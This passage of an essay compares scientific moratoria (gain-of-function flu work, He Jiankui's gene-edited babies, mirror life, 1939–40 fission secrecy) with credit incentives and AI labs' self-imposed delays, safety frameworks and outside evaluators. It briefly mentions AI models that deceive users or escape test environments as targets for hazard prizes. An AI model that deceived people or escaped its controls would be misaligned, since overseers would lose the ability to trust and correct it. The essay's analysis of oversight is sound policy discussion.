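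The US government imposed a pause of its own in October 2014, after accidents with dangerous germs at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or more deadly, and asked other researchers to stop voluntarily. In December 2017, officials replaced the pause with a special review of each proposal. The government's pause was stronger than the scientists' own because losing a grant can close a project, but it did not bind anyone with private or foreign money.

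After both pauses, people still disagreed about whether the knowledge was worth the danger. Supporters of the research say it helps them develop vaccines and predict how viruses will evolve. But Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, said in May 2025 that the research "does not protect us from pandemics" and might cause one by accident. President Trump had just signed an order promising new restrictions within months. Reason (2025) found that the deadlines had passed by September with no new policy, and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky work on viruses.

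The policy finally appeared on 28 July 2026. It ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which could make a germ more harmful in ways that threaten the public. It also limits some research abroad. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier rules applied to a list of germs, whereas the new ones depend on the possible consequences of the work. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reports that privately funded scientists may also face new oversight. The American Society for Microbiology warns that the restrictions could slow the country's response to outbreaks.

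Fourteen years of argument have led to two pauses and a ban, but no agreement on the value of the research. At Asilomar, researchers could accept restrictions because they could still answer most of their questions using weakened bacteria. Flu researchers disagree about whether they could learn what they want to know from any safer experiment. Those who believe that only the dangerous experiment will do have good reason to ask for a pause to end, because it just postpones the answer.

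### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

He Jiankui was 33 and little known outside China when he invited two couples with fertility problems to his university in Shenzhen in June 2017. Cohen (2019), in *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'*, says he asked them to join an experiment that no researcher had dared to conduct. He wanted to edit the genes of human embryos to protect the children from HIV, and then let the embryos develop into babies. Unintended changes to their genes could harm the children and be passed on to their descendants.

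Scientists widely agreed that gene editing was not ready to be used to make babies when He Jiankui did so. He probably knew their objections, since Sentinel Colorado reports that he attended a meeting in Berkeley, California, in early 2017 where scientists and ethicists discussed gene editing. But no international body could stop him. Chinese hospitals required an ethical review, and he forged one.

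He Jiankui cared about being first. He told the Associated Press that he felt a responsibility "not just to make a first, but also make it an example", and he hired a public relations specialist before he announced the births, which curiosity alone would not explain. The Chinese court that later convicted him concluded that he had wanted fame and profit. He also ran companies and said he hoped to help families affected by HIV, so being first was only one of his motives.

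A moratorium can make an experiment more tempting to a scientist who wants to be first. If everyone else has agreed to wait, the only person who breaks the agreement is almost certain to be first. That person does not need to be the best scientist in the field, only the one most willing to go ahead, as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

Colleagues could have raised the alarm. Cohen reports that the public relations specialist listed about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what He was doing, including the American Nobel laureate Craig Mello. In *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*, Choi and Marchione (2019) report emails showing that Mello learned of the pregnancy and objected, but remained an adviser to He's company. Michael Deem of Rice University in Texas may have been involved in the study itself. *The US Scientists Who Knew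 About CRISPRed Babies*, by Williams, cites a report that Deem regularly received data from the trial. Deem denies this through his lawyers and has since left Rice.

*Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019) looks at how people who had spoken with He Jiankui defended their silence. Some said they had been unsure what he intended, or had believed they had talked him out of it. Others said they had thought they had to keep his confidence, or had not known whom to tell. A norm against an experiment is weak if the people who hold it think disapproving in private is enough.

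After the news broke, more than 120 Chinese scientists signed a letter condemning the experiment (South China Morning Post, *Chinese scientists condemn 'crazy' and 'unethical' gene-editing experiment*). China's government ordered He's team to stop work, his university dismissed him, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that no journal had published his manuscripts a year after the births. He became famous as the first to do it but received almost none of the credit that usually follows a discovery. This may discourage imitators, but it came too late to protect the children.

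### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life uses mostly one form of each. Scientists can already make some of the mirror versions, but nobody has made mirror life, which would be a whole organism built from them. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that it might become possible in 10 to 30 years.

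Researchers are drawn to mirror molecules partly for practical reasons and partly out of curiosity. The molecules could lead to better medicines and might even reveal how life works at its most fundamental level, according to *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026). But immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect mirror bacteria. If the bacteria could also survive outdoors, they might infect people, animals and plants with little to stop them.

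In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* and a 299-page technical report. AAI (2025), an American society of immunologists, explains that the group asked researchers to stop working towards mirror bacteria and funders to refuse to pay for such work. Some of the group had previously tried to create mirror life. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but changed direction after studying the risks in detail.

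These scientists gave up a goal they had chosen and the chance to reach it first, which shows that researchers don't always find a reason to continue. Their colleagues had taken much longer to act on the danger. In *Mirror Image Biology*, Smith (2025) quotes a 1992 letter to *Science* which warned that mirror life would have "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life, and that anyone planning to make it should first consider this in detail.

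So far the restraint seems to be holding. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that the scientists who issued the warning do not think anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria, and that several American funders have said they will not support such work. The Institut Pasteur in Paris and the US National Academies have held meetings on the subject. No law or treaty specifically forbids the work, and *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises American policymakers to start on both now because they take so long to arrange.

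Scientists still disagree about where research on mirror life should stop. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image molecules, thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science. He and others think it is too early for a broad moratorium on early-stage research, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an article from April 2026. A ban on making mirror organisms themselves would not affect Zhu's laboratory today, but banning the steps towards them might end useful work on medicines.

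The agreement has not yet been seriously tested, because nobody is close to succeeding, and it is easier to give up an experiment that is decades away than one that could work next month.

### When a moratorium holds

Five conditions seem to have helped. The judgements below are rough, and four cases are too few to prove that any one condition is necessary.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Bird flu, 2012–13 | Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Mirror life, 2026 | Frontier AI labs, 2026 |
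|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people can do the work | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for now | Few labs, but large staffs |
| Funders can stop it | Mostly | Partly | None did | Partly | Investors could, but gain from speed |
| A safer method answers the same question | Mostly | Disputed | Partly | Partly | Sometimes |
| The pause has a clear end | Yes | Yes, but it slipped | No | No | Only for one company's delay |
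| Rivals wait equally long | Roughly | Until the last stage | No | So far | No |

A small community can more easily reach an agreement and notice who breaks it. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist who helped organise a 50th-anniversary meeting at Asilomar, told Michigan Public (2025) that only "a very tiny number of people" were doing such work in 1975. The tools are now so cheap and widespread that he finds it hard to imagine a repeat. The gene-editing case fits his explanation, since a little-known scientist could do what the field's leaders had decided not to do.

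Funders can enforce a pause only while researchers need their money. According to Cook-Deegan, when the US government in effect stopped funding research on in vitro fertilisation around 1980, private clinics continued the work with patients' fees, and the government lost its most direct way to influence or even monitor it. Funding research under strict conditions, as NIH did after Asilomar, may therefore prevent more harm than refusing to fund it.

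A curious researcher has little reason to insist on dangerous bacteria if a safer method, such as using weakened bacteria, would give the same answer. Someone who mainly wants credit may not mind waiting if every rival waits too. Giving a pause a clear end date helps with both motives, because people find it easier to put off an experiment than to give it up. But the date can pass before anyone has made the work safer, and the flu researchers were right to extend their 60-day pause when their questions remained open.

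### Breaches that nobody announces

The historical record probably makes restraint look more successful than it was. Scientists who agreed to a moratorium held conferences, published letters and later wrote memoirs about it, while anyone who broke one had good reason to say nothing. We know about the insulin team because other scientists and reporters asked questions, and about the Soviet weapons programme because its secrets eventually came out.

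We know about He Jiankui's experiment because he wanted it known. Fredrickson observes that scientists can usually be relied on to announce their discoveries, since that is how they secure priority. The wish to be first therefore gives scientists a reason to break a moratorium, but also leads them to reveal that they broke it. A scientist who was only curious could learn the answer from a forbidden experiment and tell nobody, as could a company or an army that planned to use the result.

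### The same conditions in AI

Frontier labs meet few of these conditions. Only a few organisations can train the strongest models, so their leaders could all meet in one room, as the signatories of Berg's letter could. But the organisations are in different countries, and each needs the cooperation of many researchers and engineers. NIH also made the recommendations of Berg's committee conditions for funding, but AI companies get their money largely from investors and customers, who usually want results sooner.

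Researchers can study some questions, such as those about deception or hacking, more safely by using smaller models and closed test environments. But they cannot learn everything a much stronger model will do without building it, so they are in roughly the same position as the flu researchers. Anthropic planned to end its delay of at least six weeks in January, but the delay did not require any rival to wait.

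Biologists also acted early. Berg's committee acted about a year after Boyer described the new technique, before companies had sold any products made with it, and scientists warned about mirror life decades before anyone is likely to create it. AI labs would be pausing in the middle of a race, when large businesses and thousands of careers already depend on the work.

An AI lab that broke an agreement might also be harder to catch than He Jiankui was. A scientist who edits embryos for credit has to make the result public, but a lab could train a forbidden model in secret and still satisfy its researchers' curiosity and use the model to speed up its work.

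## Changing who gets credit, and when

A scientist who obeys a moratorium may lose a discovery to a rival who doesn't. Journals, funders and employers can reduce this risk without asking anyone to be less ambitious, for instance by recording who found a result first while the finder delays publication. Nuclear physicists tried this without success in 1939 but succeeded in 1940.

### Szilard's offer to Joliot-Curie

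The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking in 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which each atom that breaks up releases particles that break up more atoms. He feared that they would allow enormously powerful bombs. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, by 1935 he was suggesting that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the forms he then had in mind. They also found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

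In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that scientists in Europce had split uranium atoms (fission). A chain reaction would be possible if each fission released enough neutrons to cause others. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, warning him about bombs and saying that he would cable if American scientists agreed to withhold results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie that he was studying fission, but did not mention secrecy, so the French team had good reason to think that he would publish if they waited.

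No cable came, and in March the French reported that fission does release neutrons. Fermi's and Szilard's groups had independently found the same thing and sent papers to the journal *Physical Review*, but after a long argument Fermi agreed to ask the journal to hold them. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf telegraphed Paris to propose that physicists keep sending their papers to journals, which would not print them until it was certain that publication would do no harm. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. As Weart points out, sending the papers to journals would certify who had made each discovery first. Participants would also still learn one another's results.

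The plan nearly worked. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a team in Washington agreed to hold back future papers. Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion. But about a week after the telegram, Joliot-Curie cabled, "my opinion is to publish now".

Joliot-Curie and his colleagues later recalled several reasons for publishing. He disliked secrecy in principle. The team thought a bomb was many years away, and expected copies of the papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. They also feared that other scientists would publish and eclipse them, because they found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were behind it. If they lost their lead, they might also struggle to raise money for nuclear power. A mistaken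 American news report, which credited the Washington team with the discovery weeks earlier, made it seem that the secret was already out.

A journal's record of dates could have addressed only some of these worries. It would have proved that the French were first, but it would not have impressed investors while the papers remained unread.

On 7 April the French team sent *Nature* an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Weart writes that the paper prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

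### What had changed by 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly continued. Szilard held back his calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded a few others to wait. One of the most important results they withheld was Fermi and Herbert Anderson's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used in a reactor. Fermi thought it absurd to hide this and lost his temper, but a senior colleague at Columbia asked him to keep it secret. German scientists later got the measurement wrong and gave up on carbon.

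Asking authors one at a time to keep quiet left gaps, because an author who doesn't recognise a danger has no reason to hold back. In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published their discovery of neptunium, the first step in making plutonium, because they had not seen its connection with fission.

At about the same time, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee approved harmless papers for publication and showed sensitive ones only to a limited number of scientists. Breit expected the sensitive papers to appear eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of the bomb project, calls the arrangement purely voluntary and praises the scientists'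 "complete cooperation". It also expresses hope that the authors would receive proper credit after the war.

Some scientists who delayed publication still got credit. Glenn Seaborg, Edwin McMillan and their colleagues submitted papers on the discovery of plutonium in early 1941, and *Physical Review* printed them in April 1946. *Out in the open* (Ball, 2004) quotes a footnote saying that the journal had received each paper on the date shown but that it was "voluntarily withheld" until the war ended. According to *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024), the journal's editor had a list of 18 withheld items and consulted the authors before printing them. Seaborg and McMillan shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 1951, but less famous authors may have lost more from the delay.

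Both plans offered to preserve the dates, so that cannot explain why the second one worked. The war probably mattered more. Ernest Lawrence, the head of a leading laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier. Americans also had less reason to fear that foreign rivals would publish first, because the French, British and Germans had already stopped. And Breit could work through a national scientific body and the journals, whereas Szilard had needed every laboratory to trust him.

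Szilard also told a government committee that physicists who had not yet made a name for themselves should not have to give up publication without compensation, and suggested adding to their salaries. Hill and Stein later found that newcomers lose the most from being scooped, which supports his concern for them.

The physicists delayed publication but kept measuring neutrons and planning reactors, and their work led to Los Alamos. Recording the date of a result and withholding it can reduce the danger of others reading it, but doesn't make the experiment that produced it any safer.

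### A share for second place

Giving more credit to whoever finishes second would also reduce the penalty for care. In the simplified model of a race, a scooped scientist gets nothing. Suppose instead that the scooped scientist gets a share *r* of the credit the same work would have earned in first place, and that a rival finishes about once a year (λ = 1).

As before, working for *m* years gives a result of quality Q = 1 − e^(−m). With λ = 1, the chance that no rival has finished by then is e^(−m), or 1 − Q, and the chance that one has is Q. The scientist's expected credit is therefore proportional to

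Q · [(1 − Q) + rQ] = Q − (1 − r)Q²

Setting the derivative, 1 − 2(1 − r)Q, to zero gives the quality at the best stopping time:

Q = 1 / (2(1 − r))

A scientist now also loses less credit by spending three weeks on a safety check that adds nothing to quality, because they keep a share even if a rival finishes during those weeks.

| Share kept after being scooped | Best quality | Working time | Credit lost to a three-week check |
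|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.7 years | 5.6% |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.1 years | 2.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 1.8 years | 1.1% |

The formula works only when *r* is below one half. Above that, the scientist would keep polishing the work forever, because the model treats a reward in ten years as equal to one today. The model also assumes that rivals keep the same pace and that a scooped scientist's share doesn't shrink as the delay grows. In structural biology that share does shrink, so these figures probably overstate how well slow workers do.

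The citation penalty that Hill and Stein measured implies that scooped biologists already keep a share *r* of about 0.79, larger than any in the table. But biologists expected a larger penalty, which would make *r* only about 0.41, and people choose their pace by what they expect. If a journal starts treating scooped papers more favorably, the change may therefore have little effect until authors believe it.

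Partial credit has a drawback when the research is hazardous, because it may lead more teams to start projects. At the best stopping time the expected credit is Q/2, so raising *r* from 0 to 0.4 increases the expected credit for starting a project from 0.25 to 0.42. Each team would take more care, but more teams also mean more chances of an accident. The increase in expected credit would be smaller if the runner-up's share came out of the winner's credit, which the formula leaves unchanged.

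Sharing credit also reduces how much credit a researcher loses by being careful, but it doesn't remove the loss, so even at *r* = 0.4 somebody who wants only credit would still skip the check.

### Journals that accept scooped work

Some journals have tried to give more credit to researchers who publish second. Marder, then deputy editor of the biology journal *eLife*, explained in a 2017 editorial, *Beyond scoops to best practices*, that the journal does not penalise a paper because a similar one came out a few weeks or months earlier. She wrote that many people knew researchers who had rushed into print without doing all the necessary controls. She also reported that more laboratories were choosing to submit their papers together and announce a finding jointly, which ends the race between them.

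*PLOS Biology* made a similar promise in January 2018. Its editorial *The importance of being second* (2018) gave scooped scientists six months after the first paper appeared to submit their own. The editors argued that two teams independently reaching the same result is better evidence than a replication funded afterwards. PLOS extended the policy to all its journals in 2020, according to its *Making strides in research reporting* (2021).

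PLOS's later blog post, also titled *The importance of being second*, explains that most of the publisher's other selective journals had previously protected authors only from the day they submitted a paper. Authors under that rule still had to hurry to submit. The six-month rule covers the period before submission, when most of the checking happens.

The evidence that these policies work is weak. The blog post calls the editors' experience "exemplary" and says the scooped studies were thorough, but it gives no figures, and authors who used the extra months well may have been careful anyway. The races Hill and Stein studied end in 2017, before the *PLOS Biology* policy began. The protein archive could still be used to test the policy, since it would show whether teams that expected rivals took longer after 2018. The effect might be small, because a promise from one publisher does little for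 a scientist who hopes to publish in *Science* or *Nature*.

*eLife* later went further, announcing that it would publish every paper it sent for peer review, along with the reviews and an assessment, as quoted in *Great news from next year eLife is eliminating accept/reject decisions* (2023). But editors still choose which papers to send to reviewers, so they could reject a scooped paper at that stage.

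Hill and Stein describe an older and more radical custom from the early days of structural biology. A team that had grown crystals of a protein could announce it, and others would usually leave them to work out the structure. This rule is ideal in Hill and Stein's model, because competition helps before anyone knows who will succeed in starting a project, but only causes haste afterward. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer. Hill and Stein don't recommend reducing competition in general, because competition also makes scientists work hard.

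### Deciding on credit before the result

Journals can also promise credit before anyone knows the answer. In a registered report, scientists send their question and methods to a journal before they run the experiment. If reviewers approve, the journal commits to publishing the result, whatever it is, provided the scientists follow the plan. PLOS's *Research revealed* (2022) describes a version in which reviewers assess a study design before data collection begins.

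The format is mainly meant to stop scientists from chasing positive results, but it also reduces the pressure to finish first. A team that has been promised publication loses less if a rival announces the answer while the team is still checking its own. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, a study in this format, people who competed to be first gathered less evidence.

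For hazardous research, the timing of the review is the more useful feature, because a reviewer who reads the plan can ask for a safer method before an accident happens. But few journals ask these reviewers to judge hazards to outsiders. Scientists might also race to get their plans approved, though a hasty plan is usually less dangerous than a hasty experiment because others can correct it before anyone acts on it.

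### Software flaws and delayed credit

A researcher who finds a security flaw in widely used software faces a problem much like Szilard's. Publishing the flaw earns credit but shows criminals how to exploit it. In coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports the flaw privately to the software's maker and agrees to wait, often about 90 days, while the maker fixes it. The researcher then publishes the details, and the maker usually credits the researcher in its own notice. Many companies also pay a reward.

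The private report establishes the date of the discovery, as submission to *Physical Review* did. But a software researcher knows roughly how long they will have to wait to publish, whereas Seaborg could not have known when the war would end. The researcher can also usually publish if the company ignores the report, so the deadline puts pressure on the company.

Being first still matters, since companies often reward only the first person to report a flaw. Rushing to report does some good, because an earlier report allows an earlier repair. Rewarding the first report suits dangers that already exist and that someone can fix. It would not have suited nuclear fission, which no manufacturer could fix, and it suits an AI model only until the developer releases the weights.

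### Review as a condition of reward

None of these schemes gives a scientist who wants credit a reason to look for hazards to the public. Funders can create one by withholding money until somebody has considered those hazards. Universities' ordinary ethics boards protect the people who take part in experiments, not the wider public. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford University, said in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' article *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that the boards' rules explicitly exclude long-range effects on society.

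Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review*, describe a board they set up to fill this gap. Researchers who want certain Stanford grants must first complete its review of how their work might harm society. According to The Stanford Daily, the board asked the researchers behind 16 grants to work with it on revising their plans. All said they would go through the process again voluntarily, and 67% said it had influenced the design of their research. Some presumably didn't answer, since 67% of 16 is not a whole number.

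These answers are encouraging, but many of the respondents would want another grant, which gave them some reason to be polite. The answers show that the review changed plans, but not that it prevented harm, which would be hard to measure in so few projects. The scheme has at least lasted, and by November 2024 its organisers had run it for five years as a requirement for grants from HAI, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, according to Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024).

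The review takes place before researchers have spent a year on a project and become too eager to see the result. Every applicant has to complete it, so none falls behind another by taking it seriously, though rivals at other universities don't have to wait. A frontier lab has no outside funder that asks for a similar review, but its managers could make access to computing power depend on one.

In 2020 the AI conference NeurIPS instead required authors, as a condition of publication, to discuss the broader impact of their work, including possible harms, in a section that did not count towards the page limit. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) explains that NeurIPS would not reject a paper solely for a poor statement. But reviewers could flag ethical concerns, and the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers.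 The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data.

That is a tiny number beside the 1,898 impact statements that *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collected from the conference. Almost every author therefore had to write a statement, with almost no risk of losing a publication over it. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), which looked for themes in a sample of the statements, reports that official guidance was limited. Authors wrote about privacy, jobs, the environment and the reliability of their systems, among other subjects, and differed in how specific and how certain they were. Neither study could show whether writing a statement had changed anyone's research.

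The broader impact statements that NeurIPS required probably changed little, because authors wrote them after finishing the work. A team that discovers a hazard while writing up a paper can leave out a dataset or a method, but it has already run the experiment. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the statements with a checklist that includes a question about negative effects on society. The checklist takes less effort, and authors still fill it in at the end of the project.

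### Dated records inside AI labs

AI researchers could prove when they found something without revealing it. A lab can write down a result, use a standard mathematical procedure to turn the document into a short string of characters called a hash, and publish only the hash. In practice, nobody can work out the document from the hash. But if the lab later releases the document, anyone can repeat the procedure and confirm that it produces the same hash.

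Biologists already use public, dated records to establish priority. Many journals now accept a preprint, a paper posted online before review, as proof of who was first, according to EMBO's *New policies on preprints and extended scooping protection*. Vale and Hyman, in *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, divide a claim to priority into disclosure, when a scientist publicly releases the discovery, and validation, when others assess it. A preprint allows disclosure to come before validation. For a dangerous result, validation should come first, and a hash makes that possible because it fixes the date without disclosing anything.

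A hash would help most when a lab wants to hold back a finished result, such as a training method that others could misuse. It would not settle every argument about credit. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, dated records could have shown who had which proof on which day, but not whether one team's work had influenced the other's.

Records of results also don't help a lab that is deciding whether to train a model, because it has no result to record. It could record its method and prediction, as researchers do in a registered report, and claim some credit if a rival confirmed the prediction first. But a company that delays a model also loses customers, and a hash can't preserve its lead in the market. Joliot-Curie had the same problem with the money for nuclear power.

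Managers have more control over credit inside the lab, where they could date each discovery from the day a team submits its work for safety review rather than from the day of the launch. In the simplified model, a check that comes after the date is fixed doesn't reduce the team's credit, however long it takes. Some teams would submit unfinished work to claim an early date, so the date should count only if the result holds up. The rule wouldn't help with researchers who mainly want to see the answer, because a review before a training run delays the answer whoever gets the credit.

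Rival labs could also treat discoveries made within a few months of each other as simultaneous, as *PLOS Biology* does. Their scientists would then have less to fear from a three-week delay. But unlike the physicists of 1940, AI labs have no editors who see every important result before the public does, and a lab that wanted all the attention could announce its result on social media.

### Prizes for finding hazards

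A prize for finding hazards would go beyond reducing the disadvantages of being careful and would reward researchers for it. Companies already reward people who find flaws in software, and a lab or a government could do the same for people who show that an AI model deceives its users or escapes from its test environment. Researchers who want to be first would then compete to find problems.

But a prize could also encourage dangerous demonstrations. The clearest way to show that something can do harm is often to build it, as the bird flu researchers did. A prize adds to the credit R in the earlier inequality, so a researcher whose curiosity and salary don't quite outweigh the hazard of an experiment might run it for the prize, even if the prize has a good purpose.

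The rules can reduce this temptation. The safest prizes would be for finding faults in existing systems, such as a widely used AI model. Those faults are already there, so finding them adds little danger as long as the report stays private until the developer has acted. Training a model to behave dangerously in order to study it creates a dangerous model that didn't exist before, so a sponsor could insist on approving the plan first and require researchers to use the smallest model that would answer the question.

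Sponsors could also decide the reward before the test, much as journals accept registered reports before the results are known. Rewarding only alarming results gives testers a reason to push a system until it does something frightening, and to exaggerate what they find. They have less reason to do either if a well-designed test earns the same credit whether or not it finds a problem. Sponsors would then need experts to judge the design, and money to pay for many tests that find nothing.

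Rewarding only the first team to report a flaw would start another race. Two teams that knew about each other might skip precautions to report first, and the loser might publish the flaw at once to get some recognition. Sharing the reward among everyone who reports the flaw before it is fixed would weaken both incentives, though friends could then tell each other about the flaw to collect several shares.

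Rewards are hardest to design for research on hazards that appear only in the strongest models. If a lab is going to train such a model anyway, rewarding people who test it in a closed environment adds little danger and may reveal a lot. But if the test requires a more capable model than anyone would otherwise build, the reward gives researchers another reason to build it.

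## What AI labs do to hold back their own research

Frontier labs have mostly limited when their staff may train, use or release a model, and have done little to change who gets credit for a discovery. A limit on release delays sales and public recognition, but the company's researchers can still use the model and learn what it can do. Only a limit on training or internal use makes a curious researcher wait. In nearly every case, the company that wants the model also sets the limit and decides when to lift it.

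### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced several such limits in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One is a pretraining delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, meant mainly to make the next model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment. In a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym, Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted the decision. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress by January.

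Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. It also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened its monitoring. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable.

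| Measure | What researchers must wait for | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before pretraining | Finding out what the next model can do | Smaller experiments and work with existing models |
| Pause on general release | Public recognition and sales | Use the new models inside the company |
| Limit on internal use | Wide use of one new model | Test that model and use older ones |
| 14-day wait | Using a new model to improve its successors | Test the new model and use it for other work |

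Anthropic can end any of these measures by itself, because it decides when its classifiers are good enough and which models advance the frontier. An earlier restraint applied only to release. Amodei says the company held back its model Mythos for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*), but the researchers who built it had already learned what they wanted to know.

The 14-day wait might curb eagerness. Researchers who want to use a new model to build the next one would have two weeks to read the safety test results first. If incentive salience explains curiosity, an answer two weeks away should also tempt them less than an immediate one. But a team could spend the two weeks preparing experiments and start them all on the fifteenth day. Amodei described a fixed period, so the wait itself does not require anyone to show that the model is safe.

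Nobody has measured how the wait affects researchers' judgement. Anthropic could get some idea by asking teams, on the first and last days of the wait, which experiments they want to run with the new model.

### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has modelled how much the measures would slow research. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, but thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The delay presumably has so little effect because Anthropic did not stop its other research, so its staff can keep improving their methods and use the improvements when the run begins.

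The 14-day wait would cause a longer delay if Anthropic applied it to every new model. Lifland estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

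Amodei wants governments to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Even that is far shorter than the "extra year or two" he wrote in September could greatly reduce the risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85 km/h.

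Anthropic could also reduce the hazard by using the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, even if the pause delays dangerous capabilities by only three days. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to indefinite work on alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Most of the first group came from teams that train and run its models. They now have different problems to be curious about, and that change could last longer than the six-week delay.

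Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a pretence.

### Who decides that a model is safe enough

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause that had been in an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In the 2026 version, the company says it cannot commit to following its own recommendations for the industry if other developers do not. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, records that its authors' first reaction was rather negative, mainly because the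 change made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy models with unacceptable risks.

Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports explaining whether it thinks the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. It aims to have independent experts review them. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that big advances in capability also need to get past the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board. The two executives help run the company that wants the model. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so the arrangement depends on trust.

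Some of the policy's strictest safeguards concern AI systems that can automate AI research. Anthropic will consider this stage reached if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. For this stage, it plans to log all critical development work and search the logs for problems, including worrying behaviour by employees. Anthropic could then discover that a researcher had run a forbidden experiment out of curiosity, which a ban on release would not reveal. It also recommends controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass, but these are among the measures it will not promise to adopt alone.

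Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. Models that reach "high" capability need safeguards before deployment, while those that reach "critical" capability also need them during development. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

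Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind must review a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing a model that has reached certain capabilities. In September 2025, the company revised the framework to extend these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

All three companies therefore have someone outside the research team review the risk, but the final decision stays within their own management and governance. An executive who approves a training run may want the result as much as the researchers do. If that makes the executive underestimate the hazard, requiring their approval will not correct the mistake.

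Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access", Johnson reports. Amodei compares such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. They can therefore see experiments that the public never hears about, and they have less to gain from a more capable model because they earn no credit for it. But Amodei does not say that they can stop an experiment, and Anthropic admitted them voluntarily.

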